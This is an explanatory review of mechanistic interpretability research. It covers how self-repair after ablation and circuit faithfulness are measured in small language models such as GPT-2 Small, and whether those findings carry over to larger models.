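# Do self-repair and circuit faithfulness findings from small language models hold at frontier scale?

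## What self-repair and circuit faithfulness measure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. In one basic experiment, they disable part of a language model and see how the output changes. The rest of the model often partly compensates, which they call self-repair. To test a claim that a small set of parts, called a circuit, carries out a task, they disable everything else and measure how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

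Most published figures for self-repair and circuit faithfulness come from models with at most a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 Small, the usual subject of circuit studies, has 117 million. Today's most capable models are far larger, though their developers mostly do not disclose parameter counts, and it is an open question whether the figures hold for them. Both terms are also used for different subjects. "Self-repair" can mean a model fixing its own code, and "faithfulness" can mean that a written chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

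### Components, the residual stream and the output score

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Much of the work on transformer internals follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

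Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer contains neurons and works on each position separately. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole layer, one head or one neuron. GPT-2 Small has twelve attention layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

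After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, by dividing it by a scale factor proportional to its overall size. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. If we hold the scale factor constant, every step between the last layer and the logits is linear, so each token's logit is a sum with one term for each component (and, in some models, a constant). This is why we can credit a single head with, say, 0.5 of the logit for "Paris".

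For many tasks, experimenters report a logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", it might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", an example from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names in GPT-2 Small. A difference of *d* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *d*, so the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Its average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". One advantage of the logit difference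 is that it is unaffected by a component that favours names in general, since such a component raises both logits equally. Zhang and Nanda add that probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

### Three ways to ablate

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different text.

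Zero ablation is the crudest method. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they switched to mean ablation, averaging each head's output over sentences that contained three unrelated names. A head that normally writes "Mary" into the stream then still indicates that a name is due, but no longer which name. Resample ablation inserts a value that the component produces on some real input, so it tends to push the model less far from its normal range of internal states than the other two methods. This is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. However, any single replacement text has its own peculiarities, which add noise. To average out this noise, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues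 (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. Researchers disagree about how much the measured amount of self-repair depends on the type of ablation.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Suppose an experimenter ablates a head but freezes every later component, and the final scale factor, at the values they had in the intact run. The output score then changes only because the head's own term in the sum has changed. That term, what the head writes straight to the output score, is its direct effect. If the later components recompute instead, the resulting change in the score is the total effect. McGrath and colleagues write both in the notation of causal inference. With *Y* the output score, *Z* the ablated component, *z′* the replacement value, and *M* all the other components, whose values in the intact run are *m*:

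$$\text{total effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y$$

$$\text{change in direct effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y$$

Here "do" means that the experimenter forces the value. One would expect the total effect to be the larger loss. Ablating a head removes its own contribution and also starves any later component that reads from it, so the damage ought to spread. Quite often the total effect is the smaller one, and that discrepancy is what the word self-repair refers to. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as a subtraction:

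$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablating the head removes that contribution, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5 ("about" because the replacement output may slightly favour the correct token by chance). The logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The deficit is the direct contribution that the intervention removed (0.5), and the output harm is the loss that remained after the rest of the network responded (0.2). The network therefore made up 60% of the deficit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses the same subtraction, treating repair as the gap between the measured output and a baseline in which nothing downstream responds.

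Measured self-repair can be negative or exceed the head's direct effect. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage rather than repair. If the logit had risen by 0.1, the formula would give 0.6, more than the ablation removed, and they found individual tokens on which the model did better without the head. Percentages are even more sensitive because they are calculated by dividing by the direct effect. A shift of 0.3 is 60% repair for a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and 3,000% for a head with a direct effect of 0.01. Any average percentage of self-repair therefore depends on which heads and tokens the experimenters included.

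The formula also gives only the total repair, which can come from different mechanisms. A backup head may contribute more to the answer than it did before, or a component that had been pushing the answer down may stop. Suppose one component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. If the first is removed, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the logit drops by only 0.3*x* and the formula gives 0.7*x* of repair.

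The final normalisation can do it with no change in any other component at all. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing downstream except the normalisation, with scale factors *S* before the ablation and *S′* after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

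If the correct-token logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale factor shrinks by 2%, then *S/S′* is roughly 1.02, the first term is 0.30, and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, almost exactly as in the earlier example, although nothing has replaced the missing head. "Repair" is therefore a slightly unfortunate word, since it suggests a purpose that the subtraction cannot establish. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the apparent compensation is a gain already present before any ablation.

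### Why ablation understates importance

Researchers often ablate components one at a time and rank them by how much the output suffers. Self-repair distorts that ranking. For example, suppose one head has a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair, while another has a direct effect of 1.5 and the rest of the network compensates for 1.2 of it when the head is ablated. Ablating the first head harms the output by 0.4 and ablating the second harms it by 0.3, so the first ranks higher even though the second contributes nearly four times as much in the intact model.

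Heimersheim and Nanda compare the extreme case to an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, so ablating components one at a time finds neither. The reverse experiment starts with a run on an altered prompt, where the model gives the wrong answer, and restores one component at a time to its value on the original prompt. Restoring either of the two brings the right answer back, so this experiment finds both.

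Repair is usually partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that even 30% of a large effect is usually visible. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit research only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the rest, so the sorting seldom changes when repair reduces their measured effects by a good fraction. It can still go wrong for borderline components, or where the network compensates for nearly the whole loss. A weak ablation effect therefore does not show that a component was unimportant, as McGrath and colleagues warn.

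### Circuits and their faithfulness

In a graph of a transformer, the nodes are components and the edges carry one component's output into another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small at the level of attention heads and MLP layers, so a circuit with one or two per cent of them is a large simplification if it is correct.

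In their subject–verb example, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and prefers "are" to "is". The experimenter runs it again on the same words, but replaces the values on every edge outside the circuit with those from a run on "The key on the cabinet". Nearly all of the network now carries information about a singular subject. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful.

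To put a number on this, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a ratio that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later adopted for *MIB*, a public benchmark of interpretability methods:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the score on the task, typically a logit difference. *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1.0, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. The subtraction matters because mean ablation preserves what all the prompts have in common, which alone can favour one answer. Without it, the circuit would get 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, and an empty circuit would get 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25 rather than 0. Wang and colleagues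 calculated the best-known early figure, 87% for their IOI circuit, without this subtraction.

A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. A score can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that normally suppress the answer, and this is a failure to match the model, just as a low score is. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for circuits that handle two kinds of garden-path sentence (sentences that invite a wrong first reading). Some papers define faithfulness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Even with the same ratio, the score depends on the type of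 ablation and on whether the experimenter ablates nodes or edges, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows for the IOI circuit.

Redundancy can also let a circuit score a perfect 1 on faithfulness while leaving out half the mechanism. This can happen when a model has two parallel routes to an answer, either of which is enough, and the circuit contains only one. Researchers therefore also test completeness by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else, and checking whether the model can still do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the two measures so that a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

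### Four meanings of "transfer"

The claim that a finding from GPT-2 Small "transfers" to a much larger model can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that self-repair, or small circuits that account for most of a model's performance on a task, also exist in larger models. As evidence for self-repair, Rushing and Nanda found it in every model family they tried, including Llama-7B.

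A claim about mechanism is stronger because it requires the same kind of process in both models. For instance, backup heads would have to produce the repair in both, or the circuits would have to go through the same steps with the same types of head. Two models could both show repair of 0.3, with backup heads producing it in one and normalisation in the other. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from the other models in their benchmark because it is so much smaller and less capable.

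Readers of the literature usually want to carry over the magnitude, such as a repair of 60% or a faithfulness of 0.8 with 1% of the edges, but it is also the easiest of the four to state badly. Rushing and Nanda report that a simple hypothesis such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%" does not fit their data, because the amount of repair varies between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Since the percentage varies within a single model, it can only transfer to another model as an average over a stated set of heads and prompts.

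The last question is whether the procedure that produced the figure still works on the larger model and still measures the same thing. Outsiders cannot ablate a head in a model whose weights its developer keeps private. Even with access, as Hanna and colleagues note, each run takes more compute and there are more edges to test as models grow, which pushes researchers towards approximations. The choice of task is another obstacle. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small got 92% of IOI prompts right, none of the addition problems and 3% of a set of grade-school science questions, so a comparison that includes it is largely limited to tasks like IOI. But the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1 8B, got only 71% on IOI, so the same prompts may not be the same test for a larger model.

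## Self-repair in the first studies, from GPT-2 Small to Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in language models by accident in 2022, while working backwards from the output of GPT-2 Small to find every attention head involved in the IOI task. They had found three heads that seemed to write the answer, and they ablated all three at once to check that they had not missed any duplicates. The model's preference for the correct name remained almost as strong as before.

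### Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 Small

The three heads are in layers 9 and 10 of a network whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. At the last word of the prompt, each head attends to earlier names and copies the name it attends to into the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. In the Mary and John sentence, they mostly attend to "Mary" because earlier heads in the IOI circuit direct their attention away from the repeated name. The copying works for names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

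Mean ablation of all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. Wang and colleagues then measured every head's direct effect again with the name movers ablated, and found that heads that had contributed little in the intact model now promoted the correct name. They labelled eight of these "backup name mover heads".

The eight heads share a label but don't all behave alike. Wang and colleagues included heads that did not already belong to another group in the circuit and whose effect after the ablation was above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly attend to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

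Two heads besides the backup heads compensated. L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10 normally lower the correct name's score. With the name movers gone, L11H10 lowered it less and L10H7 raised it slightly.

The 5% drop is a fraction of the model's whole score on the task, not of what the three heads had been contributing, so it does not mean 95% self-repair. A loss of 0.18 would mean 94% repair if the heads had been contributing 3.0, but 82% if they had been contributing 1.0. Wang and colleagues chart each head's direct effect but do not calculate a repair percentage.

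They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They also left open whether the effect existed outside their one task and model.

### Copy suppression

The two heads that push against the right answer looked odd, since lowering its score doesn't help the model on an easy task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained them by examining what one of the two, L10H7, does on ordinary web text. Early layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict words that have already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love". L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

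Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights of L10H7. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. In a simplified calculation of the head's attention, for 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attends most to the token that the model currently predicts. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except copy suppression and ran the model on web text. The stripped head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect by their main measure, which compares output probabilities, but only 45% by the absolute change in the model's loss.

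Copy suppression produces self-repair without a backup component. If an experimenter ablates the heads that predict "Mary", L10H7 no longer has a prediction to suppress, so it stops lowering the score for "Mary" and the score recovers part of what it lost.

To find out how much of the repair on IOI works this way, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (*x*) and after it (*y*). The share of self-repair that belongs to a component *c* is then

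$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers the components downstream of the name movers. Suppose a head contributed −1.5 before the ablation and −0.5 after it, and all the downstream changes add up to 2.5. That head accounts for 1.0 / 2.5, or 40%, of the repair, even though it still pushes against the right answer.

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair, which does not show how much of the deficit the model recovered. The 76.9% is a separate measure of how much of one head's everyday behaviour copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression because the two heads' preference for the correct name depends on the name movers. When they replaced what the name movers passed to these heads with values from a sentence about three unrelated names, both heads attended almost equally to the two names.

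Backup heads respond to the same signal in the opposite way. While the name movers are predicting "Mary", their output makes a backup head attend less to "Mary". Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backup head attends more to "Mary" and copies it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the residual stream direction representing the predicted name from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the output must control them, but the experiments do not identify it.

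Even in a single small model on a single task, the total self-repair combines at least two mechanisms, and there is some evidence that the mix differs between models. McDougall and colleagues found heads with the same signature in GPT-2 Medium and weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open research models. In a Stanford version of GPT-2 Small, one head opposed the correct name less after the ablation, as L10H7 does, but unlike L10H7, it attended equally to both names in the intact model. If details like this can differ between two models of the same design, there is not much reason to expect them to hold in larger models.

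### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair on a different task and in a much larger model, which had 7 billion parameters and the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements from a dataset called Counterfact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". Their output score was the logit of whichever token the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rather than a logit difference between two tokens.

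They also removed far more of the model at a time, replacing the output of an entire attention layer or MLP layer at the last position in the prompt. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

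A second response came from the late MLP layers. In the intact model, many of these layers lower the score of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated, the MLP layers erased less. This resembles copy suppression, but in MLP layers instead of attention heads. The erasure is present before ablation, which fits Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's account of repair.

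To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every layer in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recorded every direct effect again. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes downstream. For an ablated attention layer *k* in a model with *L* layers,

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(m^l)$$

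where *a* stands for attention layers, *m* for MLP layers, and ΔDE for a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at *k* because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number, and so can respond to its loss.

Suppose the ablated attention layer had been contributing 2.0 to the score. After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and the late MLP layers' contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.9. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is 70% of the 2.0 lost, so the score falls by 0.6 if nothing else changes.

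McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and every prompt. For each ablated layer, they plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope indicates how much of each additional unit of direct effect the rest of the network compensates for, and the variance explained indicates how closely the points follow the line.

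The best-known number from the paper, 92% at layer 23 of 32, is the share of variance in compensation explained by the size of the direct effect. Compensation at that layer is therefore very predictable, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the loss the network restored. A network that made up exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt would have 100% of the variance explained and a slope of 0.1. The name "Hydra effect" also fits layer 23 rather badly, because almost all of the response there came from MLP layers erasing less, and little came from attention layers taking over.

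McGrath and colleagues separately estimated that the network restored approximately 70% of the reduction in the score for the middle layers, where both responses are strongest. The slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete throughout the later part of the network. The relationship was weak for the early layers and the last layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, although ablating them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have very little after them that could respond.

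These experiments also tested whether dropout explains self-repair, a question Wang and colleagues had raised. The Chinchilla-type model repaired itself even though it had trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers during training. This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout explanation, but dropout could still make self-repair stronger, and settling that would take two models that differ only in dropout. The weaker copy suppression in Pythia provides little evidence either way. Pythia trained without dropout, but unlike GPT-2 it also uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end, and either difference could be responsible.

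If dropout is not the cause, the effect is puzzling, because no one ablates layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would give an advantage to networks that can work without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time instead of a whole attention layer, and tested the models on general text instead of factual recall. They used resample ablation and measured the logit of the correct next token on text from The Pile, a large general dataset used to train the Pythia models. For most of the models they used a million tokens.

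Their comparison covers seven models in three families:

- Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, whose names give their approximate parameter counts
- GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million) and GPT-2 Large (about 770 million)
- Meta's Llama-7B (about 7 billion)

The appendix adds plots of every head in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. In all seven models, for many of the later heads, the rest of the network partly compensated when the head was ablated. Because a typical head matters on only a small fraction of tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. The result may therefore not hold for the average token.

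They call self-repair imperfect because ablating a head usually leaves a small but noticeable drop in the correct token's logit, even after the rest of the network has responded.

Rushing and Nanda use "noisy" to mean that results vary between tokens. They plotted four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but tokens varied so widely that the average would be a poor guide to any one of them. For the other two, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit. One of these, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the network sometimes compensates for nearly all of it. Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, because they thought removing a layer was too drastic, but the results were still noisy.

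#### The share due to normalisation

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair even for attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia, as in some other models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so no other head or MLP comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation could cause this repair, through the change in scale factor that their formula for Δlogit describes.

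They tested this on L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The scale factor shrank on 90.66% of those tokens after resample ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation, and 100% after zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping, so zero ablation clearly does more than remove the head's contribution.

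Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, across many layers of most of the models. To keep tokens with tiny direct effects from distorting the average, they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped the percentages to between 0 and 100.

Rushing and Nanda warn that, because of the capping, an average of 30% could mean either that normalisation restores about 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of it or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the other seven. They acknowledge that the second reading is partly right, since normalisation repair is often larger than the direct effect. They recommend treating the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

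The paper is also inconsistent about what the percentage is a share of. Rushing and Nanda divide by the head's direct effect in the calculation, but in their discussion they describe normalisation as explaining up to around 30% of the self-repair. If 60% of a head's direct effect were restored, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the repair. One version of the abstract gives the 30% figure, while the abstract in the ICML 2024 proceedings mentions normalisation without a number.

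#### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLP layers, where McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure weaken. They traced much of this weakening, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M they ablated L10H11, an attention head just before the last MLP layer, and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. This neuron usually suppressed the correct token in the intact model, and suppressed it less after the ablation.

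A few neurons could account for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated the head L30H8 in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

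The word "sparse" needs some care here, because the largest of 11,008 neuron changes will look large even if most of the changes are noise. Rushing and Nanda recognise this, and estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the top few can add up to more than the total repair. In the three smaller models they examined, the neurons that repaired most had typically been erasing beforehand, but in Llama-7B, their largest model, this was true only of the top neuron.

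### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models learn specifically to repair themselves, but the normalisation result made them doubt it. They then considered whether self-repair might be a by-product of how transformers normally work. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which predates their paper, each layer revises the residual stream to reduce the remaining error in the answer. On this view, several heads can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it, and probably writes a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal never appears, and a later head does the job instead.

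Some of their evidence comes from the IOI heads. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model, so they are not only backups. When the experimenters fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names too. Apparently both groups respond to the same cue, and the name movers normally remove it before it reaches the backup heads.

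Another experiment added a head's own output to its input and ran the head again. If the output includes a "done" signal, the head should now do less. L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium did, and its direct effect fell further as the experimenters scaled up the added output. Other heads did more. Rushing and Nanda count both results as support because both show heads responding to work already done, but only the heads that did less fit the idea of a "done" signal.

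Other evidence, some of it equally informal, counts against the hypothesis. Self-repair did not seem to Rushing and Nanda to benefit previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before, or induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They suggest that a model may need these basic operations on every prompt and so have dedicated heads for them. Other tasks, including parts of the IOI circuit, need several heads to act in a fixed order across layers, and a later layer could not easily repeat the whole sequence. The hypothesis may therefore hold for some heads and fail for many others, and Rushing and Nanda call it speculative. It also does not predict how much repair to expect, so it cannot be used to extrapolate a percentage to a larger model.

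### Why 70% is not a constant of language models

The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues applies only to the middle layers of their model, and the slope varied from layer to layer. The prompts were all of one kind, and they list the amount of self-repair on the rest of the training distribution among their open questions. Of the figures in these studies, this one is the most likely to be quoted as a general fact, because it is round and comes from one of the two largest models.

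The size of the ablated unit also matters. A layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, some of which are negative. Suppose a layer's three heads contribute 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. Ablating the whole layer removes a direct effect of 2.0, and so does ablating the first head alone, but the two interventions remove different vectors from the residual stream, and later layers may respond quite differently. The repair for a single head therefore can't be calculated from the repair for its layer. Rushing and Nanda's single-head results, which include a Llama model of about the same size, do not fit a uniform 70% either.

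These studies also do not establish a trend with size. McGrath and colleagues tested one model. Rushing and Nanda tested seven, but the only one above about a billion parameters comes from a different family, with different training data and a different form of normalisation, so size is not the only difference. Comparisons within a single family came later.

The results below are percentages of different things, so ranking them against one another would be meaningless.

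| Study | Model | Task or text | Ablation | Result | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (117M) | IOI | Three name mover heads together; mean | Logit difference falls by 5% | The model's whole logit difference |
| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (117M) | IOI | Name mover heads; mean ablation is the paper's usual method | Two copy-suppressing heads supply 39% of the repair | The total change in downstream direct effects |
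| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla-family model (7B) | 1,209 Counterfact prompts | One whole layer; resample, with 15 replacement prompts | About 70% restored at middle layers | The reduction in the top token's logit |
| McGrath and colleagues | Same model | Same prompts | Attention layer 23 of 32; resample | 92% | Variance explained, not loss restored |
| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B; GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large; Llama-7B | The Pile, top 2% of tokens for each head | One head; resample | Partial repair of many later heads, with no single percentage | Not applicable (measured in logits) |
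| Rushing and Nanda | Same seven models | Same tokens | One head; resample | About 30% from normalisation in many layers | The head's direct effect, capped at 0 and 100% for each token |

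## Circuit faithfulness in the first studies, from GPT-2 Small to Chinchilla 70B

The name movers and their backups are part of a larger circuit that Wang and colleagues published to explain how GPT-2 Small does the IOI task. Many circuit-finding methods have since been tested on this circuit. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Each head is included only at the token position where it contributes to the task, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

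### The IOI circuit in the Mary and John sentence

An attention head computes a query vector for the current word and a key vector for each word up to and including that one. It attends most to the word whose key best matches the query, and copies information, called the value, from that word. An earlier head can therefore redirect a later one by changing the later head's query.

The prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small has to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues sort the heads that do this into seven classes:

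- Three duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went".
- Four induction heads, also at the second "John", use that information to find "went", which gives the model another record of where "John" first appeared.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the record, and change the name movers' queries so that those heads avoid "John".
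- Three name mover heads, also at "to", then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads, the copy-suppressing L10H7 and L11H10, push the score for "Mary" down.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over if the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route. They found the name movers by patching the direct route to the logits, then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the routes into the name movers' queries, and continued working back towards the input in this way.

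The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from sentences with the names swapped or moved, and inserted them into runs on ordinary prompts. A false position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model ranked "John" above the correct name. A false name reduced the difference only to 1.77, and combining the two reduced it to −3.16.

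The list contains no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left all of them running when they tested the circuit. In a separate check, ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit's published score therefore covers 26 heads plus all twelve MLP layers.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the faithfulness of 87%.

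Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit that left out the negative and backup heads and kept only two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as their main circuit, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By faithfulness alone, the cruder circuit is better, even though it omits heads that plainly affect the answer.

The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then damaging the circuit and the model in the same way should hurt both equally. For any set *K* of heads from the circuit,

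$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the full model. Take *K* to be the three name movers. The full model still gets the answer from its backup heads, but the cruder circuit doesn't have any, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and then whole classes of heads. The full circuit did well on both tests, while the cruder one did badly. They then ran a greedy search, which repeatedly samples a few random heads from the circuit and adds to *K* the one that most widens the gap. The search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). On this test the full circuit did about as badly as the cruder one.

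The circuit did far worse on greedy completeness than on any other test, and it is hard to say what the circuit is missing. One of the sets found by the greedy search consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, which don't form any obvious unit.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were ablated, ablating that head too changed the circuit's performance. For example, with the other three induction heads already ablated, ablating L5H5 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Ablating the backup head L9H0 changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score, and no head had a smaller effect. The test is lenient because the experimenter may choose a different set for each head.

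Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. A model that finds the answer by detecting the repeated name should make more errors when both names repeat, so they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence used "John", the name that was already repeated, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

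### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher still chooses the task, a set of prompts, and a matching set of altered prompts that don't produce the behaviour.

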